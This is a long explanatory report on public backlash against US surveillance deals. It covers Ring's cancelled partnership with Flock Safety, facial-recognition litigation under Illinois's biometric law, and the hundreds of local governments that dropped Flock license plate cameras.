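# When public backlash reverses surveillance technology deals and when it fails

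## How surveillance deals are made and what counts as reversing one

Surveillance technology is equipment, software or data used to watch, identify or track people. In the United States, private companies supply most of it. A surveillance deal is an agreement in which a company (the vendor) sells or licenses its product to a household, city, shop or federal agency, or connects its system to another company's. Such deals have drawn organized opposition for years. The best-known disputes involve Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business; Flock Safety, the leading supplier of license plate cameras to American police; and Clearview AI, which sells searches of faces it collected from the web. Some contested deals ended within days, some survived years of protest, and some formally ended while the monitoring continued under a different contract.

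### Who buys, and who can cancel

A household can end its own deal by unplugging the camera or dropping the subscription, but it can't control what the vendor does with other people's cameras. The neighbors and delivery drivers its camera records have no say in either decision. Only the vendor and the police can end an arrangement between them, so if customers object, their only leverage is their money and the vendor's concern for its reputation.

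Objectors have more leverage over local governments. A city council, a county board, a police chief or an elected sheriff signs the contract, and the same people can usually end it, at the latest by not renewing it when the term runs out. Council members face voters, hold public meetings and are subject to public records laws. The official who signed may still know little about the product. In March 2026 a resident asked the police department at the College of William & Mary, a public university in Virginia, how its Flock system shared data. The chief passed the question to Flock. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reported that a company vice president replied with scripted answers to other questions, ready to paste into a memo. The university called the exchange standard. It became public only because journalists obtained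 the records.

Private buyers, such as retailers, landlords and homeowners' associations, are not subject to public records requests. Managers or owners decide, the contract is private, and shoppers may never learn that it exists. At a federal agency, officials sign the deal, often by adding an order to an existing contract. The agency's leaders can cancel it, the White House can tell them to, and Congress can refuse to fund it, but residents have no local meeting where they can speak against it.

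### How purchases happen

The most visible way to make a surveillance deal is a council vote, with an agenda, a hearing and a roll call, but many purchases never reach the council. Many cities let departments spend up to a set amount without council approval, so a police chief can buy a small batch of cameras from the department's budget. Grants from state or federal programs or private police foundations make the technology look free for the first years, until the grant ends and the city has to pay for it. Free trials let officers use a product before there is any contract to vote on.

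Software updates leave even less to object to, because they can add features without a new purchase to a device the customer already owns or leases. An update can let the device recognize faces, share with another network, or find footage that matches a description typed in ordinary words. Opponents then have to persuade the vendor to withdraw the feature or the customer to turn it off.

Many of these products are also subscriptions. Norfolk, Virginia, for example, licenses its plate reader system from Flock, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Favorable Ruling for City of Norfolk in Fourth Amendment Challenge* (2026), a notice from the city's lawyers. Each time a license comes up for renewal, the city must decide again whether to keep the system, which gives opponents another chance to object.

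### Plate readers, face searches and the shared database

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera, on a pole or a patrol car, that photographs every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place, and often with the vehicle's make and color. The system can alert police at once when a listed car, such as a stolen one, goes by, and police can later search the records for cars that nobody suspected at the time. When Florida agencies removed plate readers from state roads in 2026 but left other roadside cameras in place, FOX 35 Orlando's *License plate readers and traffic cameras* (2026) addressed how the two differ. The main difference is that plate readers record each vehicle in a searchable database, while traffic cameras show the road.

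Police can search license plate reader databases without a plate number. After a series of robberies around Cleveland, officers had only the make, model and color of the robber's car. Crocker (2026) recounts in *We're Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* that the officers ran an open-ended search of two databases, found that a particular car had passed near the robbery sites, and eventually arrested its owner. Crocker works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants courts to require a warrant for such searches, but the case also illustrates why detectives value them.

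A single license plate reader shows only that a car passed one spot. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, put Norfolk's network at nearly 200 readers, whose records the city stores for weeks, and that many readers can begin to reveal a car's routine. Pooling records across agencies reveals much more. In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up a car with California plates and found some 50 sightings in several states over a month, Smalley (2026) reported in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence*. A year earlier, Texas officers looking for a woman who they said had self-administered an abortion searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including cameras in states where abortion is legal, according to Sanders (2026) in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. The sheriff said that her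 family feared she would bleed to death. Whatever their motive, the officers used cameras that other communities had bought. A city that joins such a pool lets outside agencies search its records. If it leaves, it withdraws only its own cameras, and readers in the next town still record its residents' cars.

Facial recognition depends on a database in a similar way. The software converts a face in a picture into a template, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for two pictures of the same person. To confirm an identity, as a phone does when it unlocks, the software compares one template with one other. To identify an unknown person, it compares the template with every one in a stored collection and returns the closest matches, ranked by score. The top match may be the wrong person, especially if the picture is blurred or the collection is so large that it includes more strangers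 who look like the person sought. A careful police department therefore treats a match as a lead to check. A search of local arrest photographs covers people the police have already booked, while a search of photographs from the web covers almost anyone. Because the software works on ordinary pictures, a department can use it on footage from cameras it installed years before for some other purpose.

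### Why so much rests on public pressure

American law leaves most of these decisions to the buyer. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, so police conducting a search in a criminal investigation generally need a warrant, which a judge approves based on probable cause. They need one only if what they did counts as a search. In a 1983 case about police tracking a suspect's car with a radio beeper, the Supreme Court reasoned that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements that anyone could see. The third-party doctrine also removes protection from much of what people give to companies such as banks.

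*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) weakened both ideas. Police investigating store robberies had obtained, without a warrant, a suspect's cell-site records, which show the towers a phone connects to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search because they let police reconstruct nearly all of a person's past movements at almost no cost. Sharing the data with a phone company did not change that, since hardly anyone can live without a phone. But the majority kept the ruling narrow. According to the official summary, which FindLaw reproduces, it does not affect conventional tools such as security cameras, other business records that happen to reveal location, or techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. Plate readers are a good deal like security cameras, so the ruling may not cover them.

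In June 2026, the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter* to phone locations that police obtained from Google, even for only two hours. Trial judges have since disagreed about what this means for plate readers. A federal court in California found no search where police had pulled four photographs from each of two cities' cameras. The law professor Orin Kerr, writing in Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026), called it the first ruling on the question after *Chatrie* that he knew of. On October 1, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion and threw out the evidence from the Tulsa stop, for which the deputy had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons. In late November, Sanders reported, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning and described a database hit as only a "snapshot"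 of a car at one moment.

Both sides can find support in *Chatrie*. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion set the 1983 case aside partly because that surveillance stayed on public roads, as plate readers do, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. The opinion also rejects the idea that the Constitution doesn't protect a small amount of data when police can pick it out of an all-encompassing record. So the dispute depends on how complete the record is. Google logged a phone about 720 times a day and the carrier in *Carpenter* about 101 times, while 50 sightings in a month comes to fewer than two a day. On those figures Lewis has a point for now, but it weakens as more cameras join the pool.

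Hill's view is still in the minority. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026), by Jacob Sullum, described courts as almost uniformly unwilling to treat these queries as searches, though Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, read the newest cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional. Federal appeals courts took up the question in several cases in 2026. Even when a defendant wins, the ruling only keeps evidence out of one trial and leaves the cameras and the contract in place.

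Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the Internal Revenue Service among the agencies that have bought location records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data. The legal theory is that the Fourth Amendment does not cover data bought on the open market. *Chatrie* concerned records that police had demanded from a company under a warrant, so it does not clearly apply to data that a company sells willingly. A bipartisan group in Congress proposed requiring a warrant for such purchases, but Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* reported after *Chatrie* that no such requirement had become law.

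If no court or law blocks a deal, opponents must pressure the buyer or the vendor. Some cities make this easier with a surveillance oversight ordinance, which requires elected officials to approve the technology in public before an agency uses it.

### From an apology to a ban

Pressure can produce very different results, and news reports often use "backs down" for all of them. The table lists these results from weakest to strongest.

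| Outcome | What happens | What the customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The vendor or agency admits a mistake | Everything it could do before |
| Changed setting | Someone switches off a feature, narrows sharing or shortens storage | Most of it, and all of it if someone changes the setting back |
| Pause (moratorium) | Sales or use stop for a time | Resume when the pause ends |
| Displacement | The deal ends, but another supplier, agency or program provides the same capability | Much the same, by another route |
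| Reversal | The customer cancels or does not renew, or the parties withdraw before launch, and use of the capability stops | Nothing of that kind, unless it buys again |
| Legal prohibition | A law or court order forbids the purchase or use | Nothing lawful, until someone repeals or lifts the ban |

If a council cancels one company's plate readers, the deal has been reversed if the police don't replace them, and displaced if the police sign with a competitor the next month. These outcomes can look identical on the day of the vote, so distinguishing them requires checking later what the police can still look up.

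The ranking is rough. Displacement ends a contract for good but may spare nobody any monitoring, so people under the cameras might prefer a pause. A changed setting can also have more effect than its rank suggests. In 2020 police sent Google more than 11,000 geofence warrants to find out which phones had been near a place at a given time. Google, which received more of these warrants than any other company, moved the location records from its own servers to users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such requests. No court had put an end to these searches at Google. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect location.

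### Did the outcry cause the cancellation?

A city that drops its cameras after six months of protest may be responding to the protest, but its grant may also have run out, the price may have risen, or a new chief may have preferred another product. An outcry and a cancellation can also share a cause. An audit that finds officers misusing searches can anger residents and alarm the city's lawyers, who might have ended the deal even without the outcry. Tokson writes that cities cancelled or declined to renew contracts "amid the backlash," which gives the timing but not the cause.

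The parties' later explanations are weak evidence of why a deal ended. Council members like to be seen listening, so they may credit residents for a decision already made for budget reasons. A vendor that admits protest worked invites more of it, so cost or engineering time is a safer explanation.

Documents from before the decision are better evidence of why it was made. The strongest case would be one in which staff had recommended renewal, the price and legal advice stayed the same, and members who had earlier voted yes changed their votes after the hearings and cited the hearings as their reason. Internal email is also useful, but limited. The William & Mary chief told Flock that he wanted to give correct answers to people who would rather the campus had no such cameras, which proves that the critics had reached him but not that they changed anything.

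To test whether campaigns cause cancellations, one can compare how often cities with loud campaigns cancel with how often similar cities without them do. This comparison can mislead, because campaigns tend to start where the council is already sympathetic. Renewal dates can help, since most cities set them years before anyone was protesting. If cities whose contracts came up for renewal just after a national scandal dropped them far more often than cities whose contracts came up just before it, sympathetic councils could not easily explain the difference. This method requires a list of renewals as well as cancellations, and renewals rarely make the news.

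## Ring and the police partnership it cancelled after a Super Bowl advertisement

Ring announced a partnership with Flock Safety in October 2025 and cancelled it on February 12, 2026, four days after a Super Bowl advertisement for a different product. The two companies never exchanged customer video. By then Ring had worked with police for about eight years. It had given them one tool for requesting doorbell footage, withdrawn it after years of criticism, and built another.

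### From police partners to Community Requests

Ring began signing agreements with police departments in 2018, the year Amazon bought it. Officers promoted the cameras to residents and in return got a system for asking individual owners for footage without a warrant, according to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*. Police don't need a warrant if an owner hands over a recording voluntarily. In 2019 Ring was also supplying departments with talking points and press release templates, according to Gizmodo's August 2026 article *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police*.

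Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, first wrote to Amazon about these arrangements in 2019, when Ring had more than 400 police partners (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In a later letter, Markey (2026) used Amazon's answers to report that 2,161 law enforcement agencies were on Ring's public safety service in 2022 and 2,723 by late 2025. An agency can join and rarely ask for anything, so these figures do not show how much agencies used the service. Still, agencies kept joining despite years of critical letters and press coverage.

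In the federal government's main case against Ring, the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, accused the company in May 2023 of failing to restrict its employees' and contractors' access to customers' videos. The FTC also alleged that Ring had trained algorithms on the videos without consent and neglected basic security. Ring settled, but the case did not address police requests, which continued as before. The agency later sent 117,044 refund payments to people who had owned certain devices, such as indoor cameras.

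In January 2024, Ring ended Request for Assistance, a tool police had used to publicly ask users of its Neighbors app for footage recorded near an investigation. Police could still serve Ring with a warrant or other legal order, so the headline of Roth's *Ring steps back from sharing video with police* was right to add "mostly".

Ring's removal of the tool in January 2024 turned out to be a pause of about 20 months. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, returned as chief executive to revive what Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, called its original mission of reducing neighborhood crime. In September 2025 Ring launched Community Requests, which again lets police ask owners in a chosen area for video and lets each owner decide whether to send any. Agencies must now go through another company's evidence management software, which Ring says better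 protects the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence. Tuohy, in *Ring cancels its partnership with Flock Safety after surveillance backlash*, pointed out that the result is the same for the people on camera.

Ring's first partner for Community Requests was Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Flock was to be the second, which would have let agencies using its software send requests and receive clips too. Critics objected immediately. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) argued that this was the kind of deal that would please the Trump administration.

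Much of the concern was about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Flock denies partnering with ICE, though in 2025 it paused pilot programs with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. It also says that its police customers own their data and that it can't stop them from sharing it with federal agents, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a* (2026). A Ring owner who sent a clip to the local police therefore couldn't be sure where it would end up.

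### February 2026, day by day

Anger at the Flock link had been growing for weeks before the advertisement. Tuohy attributed it to unrest over ICE's activities. Influencers claimed that Ring was giving the agency a direct feed, which was false because the link was not yet working. Some people urged owners to smash their cameras.

On February 8, Ring ran a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement in which a family loses its dog and cameras along the neighborhood's streets find it. The advertisement, which Quartz identified as "Be a Hero in Your Neighborhood," promoted Search Party, a feature Ring had introduced in 2025. Someone who has lost a dog reports it in the Ring app with a photo, and AI software compares the photo with video from participating outdoor cameras nearby. If the software finds a likely match, it alerts the camera's owner, who decides whether to share the clip. Flock was not involved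 in the feature or the advertisement. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of Their Ring Doorbell Cameras?* reports that Ring had automatically enrolled cameras that save video to the cloud, so owners who did not want to take part had to opt out. Many owners learned from the advertisement that their cameras were already taking part.

By Monday, HuffPost was reporting on viewers who vowed never to buy a Ring camera. On Tuesday, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer*, which argued that Ring already had both parts of a system for finding people. Search Party searches many cameras at once, and Familiar Faces recognizes faces at a single door, so Ring would only have to combine them.

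Ring maintained that Search Party couldn't find people. Three months earlier, EFF had asked whether Ring could identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face if police compelled it to, and Ring (2025) answered "No." That answer covered only what the system could do in November 2025, and EFF was worried about later versions.

Markey wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, on February 11. He called the public's reaction overwhelming and urged Amazon to discontinue Familiar Faces, but did not mention Flock.

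On Thursday afternoon Ring announced that the two companies had jointly decided to cancel their partnership. Ring (2026) said a "comprehensive review" had found that the work "would require significantly more time and resources than anticipated." The announcement did not mention the advertisement. Ring also defended Community Requests, which would continue. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence, Rhode Island, used the feature to ask for footage, and seven neighbors shared 168 videos within hours. Ring says police identified a new key witness from one of the videos, and that the witness helped them find the suspect's vehicle.

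That evening, Siminoff told CBS News that Ring's features were not surveillance and that customers had asked for ways to help (*Amazon ends Flock partnership after backlash over Super Bowl ad*). On Friday Markey called the cancellation "a good first step" and repeated his demand that Ring drop facial recognition.

### Weighing Ring's reason

Ring's explanation is plausible, though it may be incomplete. Four months after the announcement, the link with Flock had not launched. Police could already use Community Requests through Axon, and the Providence request had succeeded without Flock. Adding Flock would have brought in more agencies but no new ability, so a manager short of engineers could sensibly have dropped it.

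The explanation doesn't account for the timing of the cancellation. Ring has not said when its review began or what it found. A company can quietly delay a project that costs too much for months, but Ring announced the end of this one four days after the advertisement and a day after a senator's letter.

Flock's first account also differed from Ring's, giving a reason related to public expectations rather than engineering. Techyes' *Flock is “pausing further exploration of a potential partnership with Ring”* reproduced a version in which Flock described long discussions with customers, officials and community groups about accountability and lawful use, and said the companies had cancelled "based on that engagement." That statement is missing from Flock Safety's *Flock and Ring Cancel Announced Community Requests Integration* (2026), the post now on the company's site. By March, a Flock spokesperson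 was citing limited resources to Gioino, as Ring had.

The advertisement was probably not the whole cause either. People were already angry about Flock and ICE, and the commercial brought that anger to a national audience. Ring then gave up the least valuable part of its police business, a link that had no users and brought in no revenue, but kept the facial recognition that Markey had asked it to drop. Pressure very likely determined the timing and probably the decision itself, and the project's low value made it easy to give up. Internal email from January could still overturn this reading if it showed that Ring had decided to cancel before the commercial ran.

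There is little evidence that Ring lost customers, which would be the simplest way for public pressure to have worked. Before the cancellation, BGR's *Ring Owners Are Returning Their Cameras* reported that Reddit users were getting full refunds by telling Amazon that Ring had broken its terms of service. A few days after the cancellation, Axios' *Doorbell cams, surveillance tech face growing backlash* (2026) described customers posting about cameras they had destroyed. Both articles rely on individuals' online posts. No figures for Ring's sales, returns or Search Party opt-outs after the advertisement have come to light, and Amazon does not report Ring's revenue separately. Siminoff told Gioino he wasn't sure how much of the social media controversy had reached the wider population. He has an interest in saying so, but no public evidence contradicts him. Ring may have acted to protect its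 reputation without losing many customers.

### What police can still get

The cancellation changed nothing for police departments that use Axon's software. Ring confirmed that Axon was unaffected, and Gizmodo found the partnership still in place in late August. Departments that use only Flock's software lost a planned way to get doorbell clips. The deal ended before launch but the capability continued through another supplier, so in the terms set out earlier, this was closer to displacement than to reversal. Opponents did keep doorbell clips out of Flock's system, which matters to anyone who fears Flock's national network more than Axon's. *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, also objects to Axon, because of Axon's work with border authorities.

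Ring also kept Search Party after the backlash. Owners can turn it off, and Consumer Reports has published instructions for finding it among the sharing settings, some of which Ring turns on by default.

Six months later, in August 2026, Ring announced Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which may limit police more than the cancellation did. Until then, Ring's cloud services could open stored footage, so a court order to Ring could produce video whether or not the owner agreed. TAKE encrypts videos with changing keys. Ring keeps a copy of each key for 24 hours so that its software can run features such as alerts, then deletes it. After that, only the devices of the owner and anyone the owner has enrolled hold the keys. Ring told Gizmodo that a warrant for a TAKE customer's data would yield subscriber information and encrypted files.

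The protection has gaps. Police can still go to Ring for footage during the first 24 hours, and the app may briefly send the key back when an owner plays an old clip. Police can also ask the owner for footage or serve the owner with a warrant. Fight for the Future nonetheless called TAKE a victory for everyone who had organized against Ring, while urging the company to default to full end-to-end encryption, in which Ring never holds a key. Amazon began the rollout in September and says TAKE will become the default for all Ring customers once it is complete. It presents the change as a response to what customers want, which could include the February outcry but could equally reflect years of earlier criticism or competition from other camera makers. Like Google's decision to move location records onto users' phones, TAKE is a design change that no court ordered and that the company can undo.

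Ring does not appear to be retreating. In November 2026, Guariglia and Budington criticized its latest product, a small drone that films as it flies preset paths through the owner's house (*Amazon Ring’s New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*, 2026).

### Familiar Faces and the Illinois consent law

Familiar Faces, the feature Markey wanted Amazon to end, has expanded since his letter. Its alerts read "Chris at Front Door" instead of "Person at Front Door." Ring launched it in December 2025 for its newer 2K and 4K cameras. It now also works on many older models and in Canada, according to Ring's help page, *Familiar Faces*.

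The owner has to switch the feature on. When a face is close and clear enough, the software makes a template of it in Ring's cloud and adds it to the owner's library, where the owner can name it. Ring deletes an unnamed face if its cameras don't recognize it again within 30 days. In November 2025, Ring had told EFF that this period would be between 30 and 180 days, depending on the owner's video storage setting. Named faces can stay until the cameras have gone 180 days without recognizing anyone in the library, when Ring deletes the whole library. Regular visitors can therefore keep every named template stored, including those of people who never return.

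The dispute is about people other than the owner. The software has to scan every visitor's face to tell whether it is familiar, including the faces of mail carriers and neighbors' children. When EFF asked whether Ring would seek consent from such people, the company answered that it expects customers to follow the law and reminds them of this in the app. Markey added that people who want their templates deleted must ask each camera owner separately. Ring says the cameras recognize faces from at most 13 feet away, or about 6 feet for older models, so the system should miss many people on the sidewalk but catch nearly everyone who comes to the door.

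Ring owners in Illinois can't use Familiar Faces because of the state's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry, but not ordinary photographs. Section 15(a) requires a company that holds such data to publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and when it will destroy it. Section 15(b) requires a company, before it collects the data, to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get their written release. The act binds private companies but not state or local agencies.

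Many privacy laws leave enforcement to officials, but BIPA lets the people affected sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not show harm beyond the violation itself. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, however many times a company scans them in the same way. Even so, a class of a million people could claim a billion dollars for negligence alone. A doorbell camera that scans faces can hardly comply, because a courier would have to sign a release before walking up to the door.

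In an earlier case, Michelle Wise accused Ring of violating both sections by collecting and using people's biometric identifiers. In August 2022 Judge John Coughenour, of the federal court in western Washington, refused to dismiss her claims, as the law firm Miller Shah's *Alarm Bells Ring* reported. When Ring launched Familiar Faces, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon. Texas also requires consent, though only its attorney general can sue. EFF took the omissions as a strong sign that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny in Illinois and Texas. The help page now lists Quebec as excluded too. These laws kept Familiar Faces out of whole states from its launch, while the Super Bowl outcry did not keep it out of any place.

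People elsewhere have had to sue under more general laws. On June 1, 2026, Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in the same Washington court, saying that cameras had captured his face when he visited friends and relatives. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*, the suit proposes a nationwide class and seeks at least $5 million in damages. Sigwalt relies on Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws, its statute against using a person's likeness without permission, and older claims such as intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying offensively into someone's private affairs. In *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com Inc*, his lawyers cite the Illinois exclusion to argue that Ring "clearly has the ability to follow biometric privacy laws" and chooses not to elsewhere. Hagens Berman, a class-action law firm, is pursuing a similar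 case in that court, *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc. and Ring LLC*.

In September 2026 Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit. According to Kimery (2026), in *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*, they argued that the plaintiffs had not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs could not use broad state laws to create biometric claims that legislators had never authorized. The plaintiffs will struggle to answer the first argument because visitors receive no notice of a scan and can't see the owner's library. The best proof is in Ring's cloud, and plaintiffs normally gain access to a company's records only after a judge lets the case go forward. The second argument is legally stronger, because Illinois shows that legislators who want people to be able to sue over a face scan can say so. If the court accepts it, a visitor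 in Virginia will have no claim over a scan that Ring avoids making in Illinois for fear of being sued.

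## Why hundreds of local governments cancelled Flock license plate cameras

Ring ended its partnership with Flock Safety before it went live, but local governments have been dropping Flock systems that their police were already using. Between the start of 2025 and Ring's withdrawal in February 2026, at least 30 localities cancelled Flock contracts or switched off the cameras, according to NPR's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (Michigan Public, 2026). By October 22, a database kept by the Institute for Justice (2026) listed 284 cancellations. The institute is a libertarian law firm that is suing Norfolk and San Jose over their plate readers.

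Flock started in 2017 and had more than 120,000 cameras by August 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The company has said its cameras run in 6,000 communities, Rankin (2026) reported in *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*. By that count, fewer than 5% of communities had cancelled by late October, but four-fifths of the cancellations had come since the end of June.

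### What the database counts

The Institute for Justice lists 282 local governments that have cancelled or declined to renew a plate reader contract since the beginning of 2025. That count excludes duplicate entries for Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky. Nearly every entry concerns Flock. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another provider, but it includes some whose cameras are still running. Richmond, Virginia, is on it although its contract lasts until July 2027. The institute campaigns against warrantless use of plate readers and benefits from a long list, but it links entries to their original sources.

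The table sorts all 284 entries in the database, which labels the type of ending. The counts of who made each decision and why are approximate, because they come from the database's short summaries and only one main reason is assigned to each entry.

| | Category | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| How it ended | Ended early | 199 |
| | Not renewed after the term | 56 |
| | Not renewed or defunded in a budget | 14 |
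| | Cancelled before deployment | 15 |
| Who decided | Council or board vote | 133 |
| | Sheriff | 46 |
| | Police chief or department | 32 |
| | Mayor or other executive | 13 |
| | Not stated | 60 |
| Main reason | Residents' opposition, privacy or public trust | 121 |
| | Data sharing, access or security | 39 |
| | Cost or low usefulness | 19 |
| | Officer misuse or wrongful stops | 12 |
| | State orders in Texas or Florida | 11 |
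| | Distrust of Flock or a fault in the contract | 11 |
| | Vandalism or theft | 3 |
| | None given | 68 |

Many summaries would fit more than one row. Warwick, New York, for instance, cited the cost, the benefit to police and residents' privacy concerns. The labels for how deals ended are also imprecise. Natick, Massachusetts, counts as an early termination even though the town voted against renewal when a pilot expired.

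The outcry over Ring's Super Bowl advertisement did not set off the wave of cancellations. The database lists seven in January 2026, five in February and four in March. The monthly count was 22 in July, 86 in August and 89 in September. October's 30 entries cover only 22 days, a daily rate about half of September's. Either the wave was slowing or the institute had not yet recorded the latest votes.

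More than half of the entries that give a reason list privacy, trust or opposition from residents. Those explanations come from officials, but a few cases offer better evidence. In Oshkosh, Wisconsin, the council approved a Flock contract in April 2026 and unanimously rescinded it a day later, leaving little time for the price or legal advice to change.

Flagstaff, Arizona, offers stronger evidence that a hearing changed minds. Late in 2025 its police tried to save the program by taking the city's data out of Flock's state and national lookup networks, sharing it with only two local agencies and cutting storage from 30 days to 14. At a December council meeting, the deputy chief defended the 36 cameras, then residents opposed to them dominated the public comments. Mayor Becky Daggett told NPR that she had at first hoped to keep the cameras with more guardrails but came to see that the community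 had lost trust in Flock. The council voted to end the contract.

Police leaders made at least 78 of the decisions themselves. Sheriffs, who are elected, made 46 of these. Appointed chiefs also gave up cameras because of public opinion. The chief in Martinsville, Virginia, said "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system." In Manor, Texas, the chief said the department's relationship with the community outweighed the distrust the devices were causing.

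Some cancellations had little to do with protest. Greenfield, Massachusetts, ran out of money for its cameras, and Salida, Colorado, cancelled for lack of results. Itasca County, Minnesota, which cut its contracts in September, called them "easy money to cut," though by then a county could also expect public approval for cancelling.

### Who was searching the data

Flock says each customer decides whether, when and with whom to share its records. Many city officials later learned that they had been sharing records more widely than they knew, and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched their data.

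The company's statements made this worse. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, had denied that Flock had any federal contracts. In August 2025 Flock admitted the Customs and Border Protection pilot to 9News, a Denver television station. Langley then acknowledged that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate, and that Flock had not built separate permissions to keep federal users within local rules. The company said federal agencies would no longer get access to its state or nationwide lookups.

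Closing federal accounts does not stop local officers from running searches for federal agents. Researchers, journalists and officials who reviewed search records found that some local police had entered "ICE" or "immigration" as the reason for a search. In Columbus, Ohio, an audit found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches of the city's data since 2024, according to Capital Analytics Associates' *Flock cameras, public safety and use of AI*.

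Flock responded by blocking certain search terms where state law forbids such searches, and later by requiring officers to pick a type of offense from a menu. Susie O'Hara, a council member in Santa Cruz, California, objected that an officer could simply choose a more "palatable" entry. The filters have the same weakness, since they stop only officers who state their purpose honestly, and entries as vague as the Tulsa deputy's would pass.

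California law forbids cities to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but data from several California cities, including Santa Cruz, which had eight cameras, had gone into Flock's national network without officials' knowledge. Santa Cruz's audits also found California police running what looked like immigration searches. On January 7, 2026, an ICE agent killed Renee Macklin Good in Minneapolis, which O'Hara described as another turning point. Six days later the Santa Cruz council voted to end the contract. Mountain View, also in California, cancelled by a unanimous vote the next month. Oak Park and Evanston, Illinois, had already left in 2025 after a state investigation into data sharing, and Woodburn, Oregon, left in June 2026 after an audit showed that ICE had gained access.

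Texas officers' nationwide search for a woman who had had an abortion gave opponents an example that needed no technical explanation. Several speakers brought it up at the Flagstaff meeting. It was more important as an argument in hearings than as an official reason for cancelling, since the reasons summarized in the database are mostly privacy, trust and federal access. Flock's term filters now cover reproductive health care where state law requires it.

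Some governments objected to the contract itself. Hillsborough, North Carolina, left Flock in October 2025 because town leaders read one clause as letting the company disclose data to any government or third party if it believed in good faith that it needed to. In March 2026, the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, instead warned that pending proposals would put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video and drones on one company's platform (Berkeley PAB, 2026).

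Langley's treatment of critics alienated at least one customer. In an email to customers in the autumn of 2025, he wrote that Flock and the police were under "coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to defund the police. Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia, replied that local citizens were raising concerns about possible surveillance and called their efforts "democracy in action." A few days later, Staunton published the exchange in the news release announcing the end of its contract.

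### Officers who tracked partners, and misread plates

An August 2026 Washington Post investigation found more than 50 officers who had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, some for tracking former partners (Gioino, 2026, *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate*). That is few compared with the thousands of agencies that use Flock, but the true number may be higher because officers who give plausible reasons for their searches may go unnoticed.

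A few places dropped the cameras over suspected local misuse. Chesterton, Indiana, appointed a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal's searches, and its council then voted unanimously to stop using the cameras. The sheriff of St. Charles County, Missouri, ended their use after the discovery of an "abnormal pattern of searches." But misuse or a wrongful stop is listed as the main reason in only 12 of the tally's entries. Misuse elsewhere had more effect. Sterling, Illinois, cancelled in response to misuse nationwide, and Tempe, Arizona, shut down its system although its own monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped the police but that "the risk of misuse is too great."

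Langley told CBS News that Flock did not create police abuse and was the first company to build tools for finding it, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*. He has a point, since officers could also misuse older police databases, and a system that logs every search makes them easier to catch. But joining the network let an agency's officers search camera records from many other towns, so an abusive officer could track a former partner over a much larger area.

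Misread plates can lead police to stop innocent drivers. If the software mistakes one character for another, it can match an innocent driver's car to one on the list of stolen vehicles. Capital Analytics Associates reported that when Roseville, California, checked its own theft alerts, 71% came from misread plates. Even a low error rate can produce such a figure. If cameras read 100,000 plates, ten of them on stolen cars, and the software misreads one plate in a hundred, it makes 1,000 errors. If 25 of those errors happen to match plates on the list, officers receive 35 alerts, of which 25, or 71%, are wrong. Because stolen cars are so rare in traffic, even an accurate reader can send police mostly to the wrong drivers, so an officer should check the plate by eye before stopping anyone.

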